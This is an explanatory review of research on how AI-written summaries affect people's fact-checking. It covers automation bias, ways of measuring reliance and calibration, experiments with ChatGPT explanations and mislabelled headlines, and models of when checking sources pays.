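# Overreliance on AI Summaries in Fact-Checking: Confidence, Source Checking and Design Remedies

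## Fact-checking with a summary: terms and measures

Fact-checking means finding out whether a factual claim is true. Professional fact-checkers do this, and so do most other people when they look something up before repeating it. Many now begin with a summary, a short text, usually written by an AI system, that sets out what the evidence on the claim shows. Search engines place summaries above their links, and researchers and lawyers get them from tools that extract facts from large collections of documents. A good summary saves its reader a lot of work. It may also leave the reader more confident than the evidence warrants and less inclined to open the sources, so that the reader accepts any mistakes it contains. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and which part of the summary causes it, and some hold that relying on a summary is usually sensible anyway. They disagree partly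 because their experiments measured different things.

### One claim, step by step

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted fact-checking, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues used a claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never produce as much energy as went into building it.

Someone checking this claim alone first has to decide what it asserts, such as whether it covers every windmill or only badly sited ones, and then look for evidence. One document traces the claim to a misrepresented quotation. The original said that a poorly placed windmill may never pay back the energy used to make it, but that one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A second document reports that making a turbine takes no more energy than the turbine produces over its working life. The reader weighs the two and concludes that the claim is false, or perhaps that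 it distorts something true. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) describes much the same sequence for professionals, who pick out the statement, frame questions about it, obtain evidence and reach a verdict. The paper adds that many claims are partly correct, or correct but misleading without context, and that conveying this is a large part of the job.

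Participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues entered the process much later. They saw the claim, an AI system's verdict ("False"), the system's certainty (31%) and, in two of the three groups, a few numbered paragraphs of reasons. The two documents were hidden in boxes that participants could click to open. The searching, reading and weighing were already done, so participants only had to decide whether to accept the verdict and whether to open the boxes first.

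Earlier tools left more to the reader. Nakov and colleagues describe a 2020 system that wrote "briefs" for fact-checkers, with background passages and answers to questions drawn from the claim, and left the conclusion to them. Most of the fact-checkers the British organisation Full Fact had interviewed by then did not expect tools to automate the verdict in the foreseeable future. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind tool that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and rates the sentence. On 1,918 sentences from an AI model's answers, it was right 87.7% of the time. People who worked without it but could search the web averaged 75.1%.

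### What a summary contains

A summary, or brief, is any short text of this kind that a reader sees before the evidence. The verdict is the judgement itself: true, false or unsettled. The explanation is the tool's stated reasons for that judgement. Evidence means the original passages, documents or data, not anyone's account of them. In the windmill case, the numbered paragraphs are the explanation and the two documents are the evidence. Quotations inside an explanation are hard to classify because the words are original but the tool chose them. Jain and colleagues told their participants that quoted text really came from the web page but might still be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

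Experiments vary these parts separately, and the parts an experiment holds constant limit what it can show. Warren and colleagues varied the explanation but showed every group the verdict, so their results provide little evidence about the verdict's effect. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, gave one group a full article, a second group the three most relevant paragraphs from it, and a third an AI-written explanation that took a position on whether an answer was correct, which combined explanation and verdict. Jain and colleagues separated the parts most fully, showing different groups different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. One of their conditions, evidence-only assistance, provides search results and quoted passages with no reasoning or verdict. Its appeal rests partly on an older theory about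 which stages of a task are safe to automate.

### Automation bias

In the 1990s, psychologists who studied cockpits, nuclear plants and other highly automated workplaces began writing about automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own looking and thinking. In *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. People commit an error of commission when they follow the aid's advice without checking it, or despite other information that contradicts it. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

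In the report's first experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required a button press. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges were on the same screen.

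Yet the aided students did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 events out of 100 against 83.68. The abstract of Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), which also compares a simulated flight task with and without such an aid, reports that the unaided participants did better. These statements can both be true if the first counts every event and the second focuses on events where the aid failed. Anyone reading a study of AI summaries faces the same choice between overall performance and performance when the AI is wrong.

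The two errors also respond differently to training. In a second experiment in the NASA report, students taught about both errors beforehand made fewer errors of commission (2.59 out of six, against 3.84 with ordinary training), but their errors of omission did not change significantly.

For the windmill claim, an error of commission would be to accept a verdict of "True" despite having two documents that contradict it. An error of omission would be to miss the point about good and bad sites because the summary leaves it out. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that the literature mostly treats overreliance as error of commission. Fact-checking experiments that score only the final verdict also overlook errors of omission, since a reader can reach the right verdict and still have missed something important.

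The comparison with cockpits is limited because glancing at a gauge takes a moment, whereas opening and reading a document takes minutes. On the other hand, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the field, finds that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. People who judge one claim at a time in a quiet experiment may therefore be more careful than people with a queue of claims to check.

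### Accuracy, acceptance and errors caught

An invented example shows how the basic measures relate. A reader working alone gets 75 of 100 claims right. A summary with a true-or-false verdict is right on 90 of the same claims. Given the summary, the reader follows 97% of the right verdicts and rejects 40% of the wrong ones. That makes 87.3 correct answers from the 90 right verdicts and 4 from the 10 wrong ones.

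Accuracy, the share of the reader's answers that are correct, has risen from 75% to about 91%, slightly above what the summary would have scored unread. By that measure alone, the summary is a clear success. The acceptance rate, the share of the tool's answers that the reader adopts, is 93.3%, made up of 87.3 right verdicts and six wrong ones. The reader has caught the other four of the tool's ten errors, or 40%. The reader has also rejected 2.7 right verdicts, which is underreliance. How much the six missed errors matter depends on the claims, and on whether catching them would have been worth the effort of checking.

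Irons and colleagues observed very similar behavior in readers. Their 162 participants judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong. Participants' accuracy was 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with the three paragraphs and 80.8% with the AI explanation, but these differences were not statistically significant. Participants accepted 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% of the answers, respectively. The researchers treated 70% as the appropriate acceptance rate because 70% of the answers were right.

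The share of errors caught can be calculated from these averages. Correctly accepted answers count towards both accuracy and acceptance, so accuracy minus acceptance equals errors caught minus errors missed. If *c* is the share of errors caught, this difference is 0.3 × (2*c* − 1). That gives roughly 74% caught with the article, 81% with the paragraphs and 40% with the explanation. Readers of the explanation accepted about 98% of the right answers. Part of their shortfall in catching errors is due to the set-up, because they could not open the article. Still, the share of errors caught differed by more than thirty points where accuracy differed by five.

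Acceptance alone is a weak guide, because a person who accepted 70% of those answers at random would match the benchmark exactly but catch only 30% of the errors. The definition of acceptance also varies between studies. Warren and colleagues first asked participants whether each claim was true, but in trial sessions participants read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then asked them to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, so a participant who declined the prediction had not necessarily judged it wrong.

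Measured accuracy also depends on how answers are scored. *Althea* (2026), another experiment on AI-assisted checking, let participants answer "Not Enough Evidence" as well as "Supported" or "Refuted". Jain and colleagues also offered several answers but reduced them to two for analysis, counting both "unsupported" and "disputed" as inaccurate. They marked "can't confidently assess" as an error, so participants who said they were unsure received lower scores.

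### Why overreliance needs an unaided group

Overreliance means accepting a tool's output when it is wrong. The invented example seems to contain six such cases, but some claims are hard for everyone, and the reader might have got some of the six wrong without a summary. The table gives the number of correct answers under two assumptions about how the reader would have done alone.

| | Summary right (90 claims) | Summary wrong (10 claims) | All 100 |
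|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone, mistakes spread evenly | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75 |
| Reader alone, the ten are unusually hard | 71 | 4 | 75 |
| Reader with the summary | 87.3 | 4 | 91.3 |

The summary turned 3.5 correct answers into mistakes under the first assumption and did no net harm on those ten claims under the second, although the reader accepted six errors in both cases. To find out which assumption is closer to the truth, researchers need people to judge the same claims without the summary.

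Jain and colleagues define overreliance as how much less accurate people with the tool are than people without it on the items the tool gets wrong. On the 280 sentences where the tool was least confident, unaided people were right 71.3% of the time when the tool was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. They were therefore wrong more than a third of the time on the sentences the tool got wrong, without having seen its verdict. Jain and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in sorting items by the final verdict, since a tool that gets the verdict wrong may still have supplied sound quotations.

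Researchers can also ask each person for an answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when someone already agrees with the AI, agreeing afterwards does not show reliance. With a first answer, researchers can calculate how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right reject incorrect advice. Ideally both figures are 100%. For numerical answers, Ibrahim and colleagues describe a "weight of advice", which is how far a person's estimate moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance between the first estimate and the advice.

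Having people commit to an answer before they see the summary is a known way to reduce overreliance, a form of cognitive forcing. It also removes the situation being studied, in which people see the summary first. Using a separate unaided group avoids both problems but means comparing averages across different people. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance and notes that researchers often use the term interchangeably with appropriate trust. Trust is an attitude that researchers measure with questionnaires, while reliance is a behavior.

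### Sources opened, confidence and calibration

Source checking means opening and reading the evidence behind a summary. Warren and colleagues put each document one click away so they could count how many each participant opened. Because a click does not prove that someone read the document, they also asked participants what they had based each decision on. They could not measure independent search, which means looking for evidence the tool did not supply, because they provided two documents with each claim and designed the task to discourage outside research. Irons and colleagues discarded responses on articles where participants appeared not to have used the material provided. This exclusion suits a study of how well people judge the material they look at, but it makes the results a poor guide to whether people look at it at all.

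Confidence is a person's own rating of how sure they are. *Althea* and the study by Irons and colleagues use a scale of one to five, and the study by Warren and colleagues uses one to seven. Calibration is how closely such ratings match how often the person is right. Someone who is 80% sure of each of 100 answers is well calibrated if about 80 are correct. A rating of four out of five doesn't correspond to an exact percentage, so studies with these scales usually have to look for confidence that rises when accuracy doesn't, or stays level while accuracy falls.

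A reader can be well calibrated on average but overconfident when the summary is wrong, which is when calibration matters most. Suppose the invented reader is 91% sure of every answer. Over all 100 claims, that confidence almost exactly matches the reader's accuracy. On the ten claims where the summary is wrong, the reader is still 91% sure but answers only four correctly.

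## The case that a summary stops people checking

The argument is that even careful readers may stop checking sources when they have a summary. A summary is fluent and complete, so reading one feels like getting the answer. People normally stop looking when they feel they know enough, so they have little reason to open the sources. They then repeat any mistake in the summary in their own verdict, even one that they could have found by spending a few minutes with the evidence. Asking a second person gives little protection, because many people read the same summary and make the same mistake. The evidence is strongest for the claim that errors get through and weakest for the claim that people stop searching because they feel informed.

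### Feeling informed

In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher Nguyen argues that people often stop thinking about a question once it seems clear to them. They cannot fully investigate most of what they have to decide, so they need a quick way to tell when they have thought enough. Relying on clarity is a sensible way to ration effort, but a subject can seem clear to someone who has not understood it. Writers who want to mislead can exploit this, because it is easier to make everything fit when they don't have to be accurate. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical scores that bureaucracies use. The scores are the closer parallel to AI summaries, because they can mislead without anyone intending it. Nguyen presents the account as a plausible hypothesis that ties together findings from several fields, and does not test it directly.

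Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, tested a related idea on 1,261 people. Participants read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and the arguments for one side only. The two groups rated their information as equally adequate and themselves as equally competent to decide, but those who read only one side were more confident (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale). In the control group, 55% favored merging. That share was more than 30 points higher among people who read only the arguments for merging, and more than 30 points lower among people who read only the arguments against.

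Some of the one-sided readers then received the missing arguments. Their confidence fell to 67, and as a group they now favored merging about as often as the control group. Reading the second article therefore undid much of the effect of the first, but the researchers gave it to them, so the experiment does not show whether they would have looked for it. Their reported curiosity suggests they might have. Participants rated how curious they would be to read a second article at an average of 70 out of 100, and those who felt better informed were slightly more curious. Feeling informed may stop people from searching only when searching further also takes effort.

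### ChatGPT explanations in 2023

The first experiments on AI summaries used models much weaker than today's, so their error rates are out of date. The experiments are still useful because they recorded what people did when the model was wrong.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each. The claims, half of them true, came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others. One group of 16 saw only the claims. A second group also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and a third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) of whether the claim was true and why. A fourth group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw both the paragraphs and the single explanation. ChatGPT worked from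 the same ten paragraphs, and its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

Overall, the explanation helped people about as much as the paragraphs did and took less time to read. People were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. The paragraphs took about two and a half minutes to read per claim, and the explanation took one. But how the two compared depended on whether the explanation was right.

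| Help given | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did 14 points worse than people with no help and 19 points worse than people with the paragraphs. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, which suggests that they did not notice anything wrong. When they explained their decisions, many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. Those who caught an error had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. One explanation, for instance, called a claim false and then gave facts that supported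 it.

The paragraphs would not have helped most of these readers, however. People who had them were right 54% of the time, little better than guessing. For almost a fifth of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the necessary evidence, and ChatGPT was also wrong more often on those claims.

The experiment's main result is also weaker evidence that summaries stop people checking than it seems, because people in the explanation group had no paragraphs to open. The group that received both the explanation and the paragraphs is a better test. They took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people with the paragraphs alone, and most wrote that they had relied on the paragraphs, so the explanation evidently did not stop them reading. But when the explanation was wrong, they scored 43%, compared with 54% for people who had only the paragraphs. With 16 people per group, that gap could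 be due to chance. If it is real, the harm comes from reading the evidence with an answer already in mind.

The confidence results did not fit the argument either. Readers of the explanation were less confident than readers of the paragraphs, whether they were right or wrong.

Later experiments partly support this. In the study of wildlife articles by Irons and colleagues, readers of an AI explanation also caught far fewer errors than readers of selected paragraphs, and they too could not open the source. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) put two evidence passages one click away, and explanations did not increase overreliance. Most participants opened both passages for every claim, and some used them to recognize that persuasive explanations were misleading. Explanations seem to do the most harm when readers have nothing else to consult, but these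 experiments do not show how often people elsewhere read only the explanation.

### Arguing both sides

Si and colleagues included the two-sided explanations as a possible remedy for overreliance, since readers who aren't given a single verdict have to compare the arguments. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the one-sided explanation was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. Both differences were statistically significant. Because the one-sided explanation was right on most claims, the loss outweighs the gain, and overall accuracy with both sides works out at roughly 69%, a few points below accuracy with the paragraphs alone.

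The problem arises because ChatGPT could argue well for falsehoods. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. When arguing against the claim, ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth, but when arguing for it, ChatGPT simply repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia. Readers mostly chose whichever side sounded stronger. The choice was easier in about a quarter of cases, because both explanations gave the same answer even though ChatGPT had been instructed to argue opposite sides.

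Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, repeated the comparison with entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They recruited high school graduates who could follow the explanations but rarely solve the problems, and they made half of the AI's answers wrong. Their figures imply that people accepted about 53% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 58% with an explanation supporting the answer and 47% with arguments for and against it. For right answers, the figures were 61%, 75% and 68%. As before, two-sided explanations made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but people accepted fewer right answers than they did with one-sided explanations. The differences are small, and each group had only 25 people, who judged eight answers each.

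Other researchers have had AI models argue the two sides live. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares a three-round debate between two copies of GPT-4o with a single AI consultant that takes questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also favor debate for human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In the 2025 experiment, people recorded their own judgement before hearing any argument, so unlike readers of a summary, they did not start from the AI's answer.

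### Mislabelled headlines

Si and colleagues used trivia claims, about which few people have a view. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, used political news. They recruited 2,159 Americans and showed them 40 headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. ChatGPT 3.5, without access to web search, had assessed every headline beforehand. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and expressed uncertainty about the other two. It called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false and expressed uncertainty about 13.

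The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. It was 4.5 points lower among people who had to view ChatGPT's assessments than among those who saw only the headlines, although the difference was not statistically significant. But belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.75 percentage points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. The second result rests on just two headlines, and other experiments on an AI that says "I don't know" are relevant to whether it generalizes.

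Deference cannot explain the whole pattern. If people had adopted ChatGPT's verdicts, they would also have stopped believing the 18 headlines it correctly identified as false, but their belief in those did not drop significantly. They picked up some of its errors but benefited little from its correct answers. Fact-checks written by people did raise discernment, by 18 points, but they were better fact-checks regardless of who wrote them, because they always gave a definite, correct verdict and commented on the publisher's reliability.

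Another group could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessment. Those who looked were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that it had correctly called false. This does not show that reading the assessment caused the belief, because people may have looked to confirm what they already believed and then ignored what they found. If so, the assessment did not stop them checking or correct their belief.

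*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports a similar test with GPT-5.1, which searched the web and cited its sources. The 705 participants rated their trust in a headline from one to five, questioned the chatbot and then rated the headline again. The researchers gave the chatbots a left- or right-leaning slant, which made little difference. The table shows how much trust changed on average in the two studies.

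| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

This confirms that wrong verdicts mislead. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it. People were less swayed when the chatbot called a false headline true. But right verdicts now helped as well, and they were far more common, since the chatbots labelled between 80% and 91% of headlines correctly. A verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, the opposite of what DeVerna and colleagues had found. In the newer study, He and colleagues suspect that the results differ because their chatbot could search and had fact-checking instructions, the headlines were recent, and participants could ask questions instead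 of reading fixed text. Each of these differences also makes a summary more worth relying on, so a better tool weakens the case against summaries on average, but its remaining errors can still mislead readers.

### Lost independence

When several people rely on the same summary, they also lose the benefit of checking a claim independently. Suppose three people check a claim independently, each with a 75% chance of being right, and go with the majority. The chance that all three are right is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, also about 42%. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time. If all three instead adopt the verdict of one summary that is right 75% of the time, the majority is right only 75% of the time. Their agreement is also misleading, because they are all wrong on 25% of claims, compared with fewer than 2% for three independent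 checkers.

A better summary, one that is right 90% of the time, is more accurate than the three independent checkers, and it would take five of them to come close. But when people check independently, one of them may still notice the error, which matters most where a single mistake could spread widely.

*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models a related problem in research. Readers can ignore a paper, trust it or check it, and they choose based on the author's reputation, defined as the chance that the paper is right. If a reader gains 1 from a correct result, loses 2 by trusting a wrong one and loses 0.2 in effort by checking, then checking is the best choice for papers with a 20% to 90% chance of being right. Readers ignore anything below that range and trust anything above it. AI makes papers easier to write, so more of them compete for the same attention and the loss from checking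 each one grows. When that loss reaches 0.5, the range shrinks to between 50% and 75%, and at two thirds nobody checks anything. Readers in this model stop checking because it is no longer worth the effort, even without an illusion of clarity.

Readers with too many papers to read can ask an AI what most of them conclude. Kuhle assumes that a share *s* of the papers copies one AI's answer, so these are either all right or all wrong. The rest are independent, and each is right with probability *q*. When the AI is wrong, only independent papers can be right, and those that are make up *q*(1 − *s*) of the total. They form a majority only if *s* is below 1 − 1/(2*q*). With *q* at 75%, that limit is one third. Below the limit, a summary of a large literature is almost certain to be right. Above it, the summary is right only as often as the AI, and everyone who reads it gets the same errors.

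The limit depends on the assumptions. If the copying authors adopt the AI's answer only half the time and otherwise work independently, it doubles to two thirds. If an AI also reviews the papers and admits only half of those that disagree with it, the limit drops to about 11%. These results come from a simplified model in which a summary counts papers without weighing their quality, and Kuhle does not estimate how much real literature copies an AI. Still, the model shows a weakness in source checking, since the documents behind a summary may agree only because their authors asked the same AI. Using a second AI may not help much. Kuhle cites a study of more than 350 language models in which, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time.

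### What separate checkers already share

The majority-vote calculation overstates the accuracy of human checkers because it assumes their errors are independent. People who look up the same claim tend to find the same few pages, and those with similar backgrounds make similar assumptions, so their errors are correlated even if they never see a summary. A fair test has to measure how much the summary adds to that correlation.

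*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to the headlines used by DeVerna and colleagues. It compared giving people AI advice with having a person and the AI judge separately. If the two agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Judging separately was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about four and a half points overall. On the headlines, its advantage was three points, but the margin of error included zero.

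That supports keeping judgements apart, but the gain came from cases where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, the separate procedure did about 12 points worse than people given advice. When the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The tiebreakers had not seen that answer, so those who agreed with it made the same mistake independently, presumably because the same cases are hard for people and machines.

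By comparison, advised people who disagreed with a wrong AI kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Their task was easier than the tiebreakers' because they already had the right answer. In six of the ten sets, they had also given that answer before seeing the advice, unlike someone who starts with a summary. When advised people disagreed with a correct AI, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. In these data, ignoring good advice reduced accuracy more than following bad advice did.

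The averages reported by Si and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a summary adds to the errors people would share anyway. Suppose that readers err independently of one another within each column of the first table above, and that 78% of claims belong in the first column. A majority vote among three people would then raise accuracy from 73.5% to 81.4% with the paragraphs, a gain of about eight points, and from 75.6% to 80.6% with the explanation, a gain of five. If all their errors were independent, either group would gain a little over nine points. Shared difficulty therefore reduces the gain by about one point with the paragraphs and by more than four with the explanation. The groups finish less than a point apart, which means little with 16 people behind each average. The smaller gain with the explanation has a clearer cause, because accuracy in that group differed by 52 points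 depending on whether ChatGPT was right, compared with 25 points in the group with the paragraphs.

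## The case that relying on a summary is often reasonable

Reading the sources behind one claim takes minutes and gains the reader little if the summary was right. When most summaries are right, accepting one without opening the sources may be the best use of a reader's time, even though some errors get through. People who hold this view can grant that readers of summaries miss errors. They argue that catching those errors often isn't worth the effort, and that people who do check sometimes end up with a worse answer than they started with. The experiments give good support to the claim that people check less when checking takes more effort, but weaker support to the claim that they check about as much as they should.

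### Weighing the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice, though many researchers treat it as a bias. On their account, people compare the effort of checking an AI's answer with what a right answer is worth to them, and accept the answer unchecked when the effort is too great. The comparison need not be conscious. If the account is right, people should check more when checking gets easier or when a right answer is worth more.

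The researchers tested this by giving 731 people mazes to solve. Each maze had four possible exits, and an AI suggested one. The suggestion was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone were in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and this path ran through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

Without the path highlighted, people accepted more wrong suggestions on medium-sized mazes than on small ones. Highlighting the path reduced these errors on the largest mazes, because following a line took far less work than solving the maze, but it made no clear difference on smaller ones. Writing the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help at any maze size, since people still had to trace it themselves. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw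 it accepted a wrong suggestion.

In one experiment, participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct answer was higher. The bonus was one cent in half of the mazes and 50 cents in the other half. If an AI is wrong on a fifth of the mazes, checking its answers earns at most an extra ten cents per maze on average at the higher rate. At the lower rate it earns at most a fifth of a cent, so it isn't careless to skip searching a maze of 2,500 squares.

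These results show that people adjust how much they check, but not that they check the right amount, because someone who checked too little at both rates could produce the same pattern. Mazes are also easier to check than claims. A path through a wall is plainly wrong, whereas a faulty summary may leave out the document that contradicts it. In this respect, a prose summary is closer to the list of directions than to the highlighted path. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 review, draws a similar distinction between sources, which make an answer easier to verify, and explanations, which may only make it feel complete.

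### When checking pays

A simple rule shows how the costs and benefits fit together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a reader has a summary's verdict and can either accept it or open the sources first. Let *p* be the chance that the summary is wrong, *q* the chance that checking reveals the error, and *r* the chance that checking turns a right verdict into a wrong one. Let *L* be the loss from ending up with a wrong verdict and *c* the cost of checking, in the same units. Checking corrects an error with probability *p* × *q* and creates one with probability (1 − *p*) × *r*, so it pays when

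[*p* × *q* − (1 − *p*) × *r*] × *L* > *c*

The table assumes that checking reveals 70% of errors (*q* = 0.7) and spoils 5% of right verdicts (*r* = 0.05).

| Chance the summary is wrong (*p*) | Errors corrected per 100 claims | Errors created per 100 claims | Checking pays if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 4.75 | never pays |
| 0.10 | 7 | 4.5 | 40*c* |
| 0.20 | 14 | 4 | 10*c* |
| 0.30 | 21 | 3.5 | about 6*c* |

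If a check takes five minutes and one summary in ten is wrong, checking is worthwhile only when a mistake would waste more than three hours and 20 minutes of work. If three in ten are wrong, the threshold drops to about half an hour. The AI tool that Jain and colleagues tested was wrong on about 12% of sentences, which would put the threshold at roughly 24 times the length of a check.

The threshold depends heavily on *r*, the chance that checking turns a right verdict into a wrong one. At *p* = 0.10, the threshold would be about 14*c* instead of 40*c* if *r* were zero. With *r* at 0.05, checking creates more errors than it corrects whenever fewer than about 7% of summaries are wrong, however much is at stake. Kuhle's model of readers and research papers has no such limit because it assumes that checking always reveals the truth.

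A check is also worthless if no result would change what the reader does. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), which studied AI models, not people, includes 74 scenarios in which a model could pay to test a partner before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of them. In 17 scenarios, even a free test would not have reduced later costs, because no result could have changed the decision. Similarly, a reader who does not intend to repeat the windmill claim, true or not, may have little reason to open the two documents.

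### Full pages compared with summaries

The rule assumes that readers can use the sources to correct the summary. Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, tested how much people gain from reading a full page instead of a summary of it. They took 120 statements that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", with 20 at each step. They collected at least ten webpages about each statement and had a small language model, Llama-3-8B, summarize every page as a list of relevant points, without asking it for a verdict.

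Two groups of 100 American online workers then rated the statements, and each statement received five ratings from each group. Both groups saw titles and short extracts, as in a search engine. Clicking on a title opened the full page for one group and only the summary for the other.

Workers who read full pages and workers who read summaries both matched PolitiFact's rating 31% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Their ratings were off by an average of 1.27 steps with full pages and 1.30 with summaries. The difference was not statistically significant, and given the margin of error, the advantage of full pages is at most about 0.17 of a step. A judgement took roughly 142 seconds with full pages and 123 with summaries, so workers could make about 15% more judgements in the same time with summaries. The paper's conclusion describes the gain as nearly double, but its results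 support only the 15% figure.

The extra 19 seconds therefore did not measurably improve accuracy. But few of the people with full pages were checking thoroughly. In both groups, about 85% opened only one link per statement, and they had little reason to open more when the pay was about £2 for eight statements. The experiment mostly compares a quick look at one page with a quick look at its summary. Summaries could also have reduced accuracy on statements where they misrepresented the page, without this showing in the averages.

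Workers who read summaries agreed with one another more but were no more accurate. When Roitero and colleagues took the most common of the five ratings for each statement, accuracy rose from 31% to 42% with full pages and to 38% with summaries. The gap between the groups could be due to chance, but we would expect a gap in this direction if people who read the same summary make the same mistakes.

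Summaries that include a verdict can make users more accurate overall. Participants in the *Althea* experiment, for example, judged claims more accurately while they had the tool. But even when a tool raises accuracy, its users might do better still by checking some of its answers.

### Searches that mislead

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that the chance of checking spoiling a right verdict can be considerable. In five experiments, they showed Americans popular news articles, in most cases within three days of publication, and had professional fact-checkers rate the same articles. In the first experiment, participants encouraged to search online before judging were 5.7 percentage points more likely than the others to call a false or misleading article true, a relative increase of 19%.

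In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched online and judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false. The effect was about as large for articles three to six months old and for articles about COVID-19.

These figures describe only false articles. Taken as values of *r* and *q*, they would mean that checking reduces errors only if the first verdict is wrong more than 75% of the time. But searching tended to make people believe articles whether or not they were true, which helps when an article is true. In the first experiment, it raised belief in true articles by 7.2 points, and participants judged nearly three times as many true articles as false ones, so searching did more good than harm overall. In the second experiment, the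 gain on true articles was only about two points and could have been due to chance, and the good and harm roughly cancelled out.

The participants were also searching independently, without an AI summary that cited sources. Opening a document that a summary cites may be safer, because the reader does not have to choose search terms. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the search results. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Often the only pages that use a false story's distinctive wording are other versions of it. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Aslett and colleagues did not assign people to reliable or unreliable results,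 so other differences between the two groups may explain part of this.

Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, reanalyzed the searches from the fifth experiment and concluded that how people search matters more than whether they search. People who recognized a false article had made slightly more searches and borrowed fewer words from its headline. A skilled searcher should therefore have a higher *q* and a lower *r* than an unskilled one. But the skill proved difficult to teach quickly. In an experiment with 200 people, Elsweiler and colleagues displayed one of four search tips beside the results, and no tip significantly improved the quality of people's search results. The tip to read all the results looked most promising. Of the people who saw it, 78% recognized a misleading article, compared with 60% of those who saw no tip, but the researchers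 did not test this difference for statistical significance.

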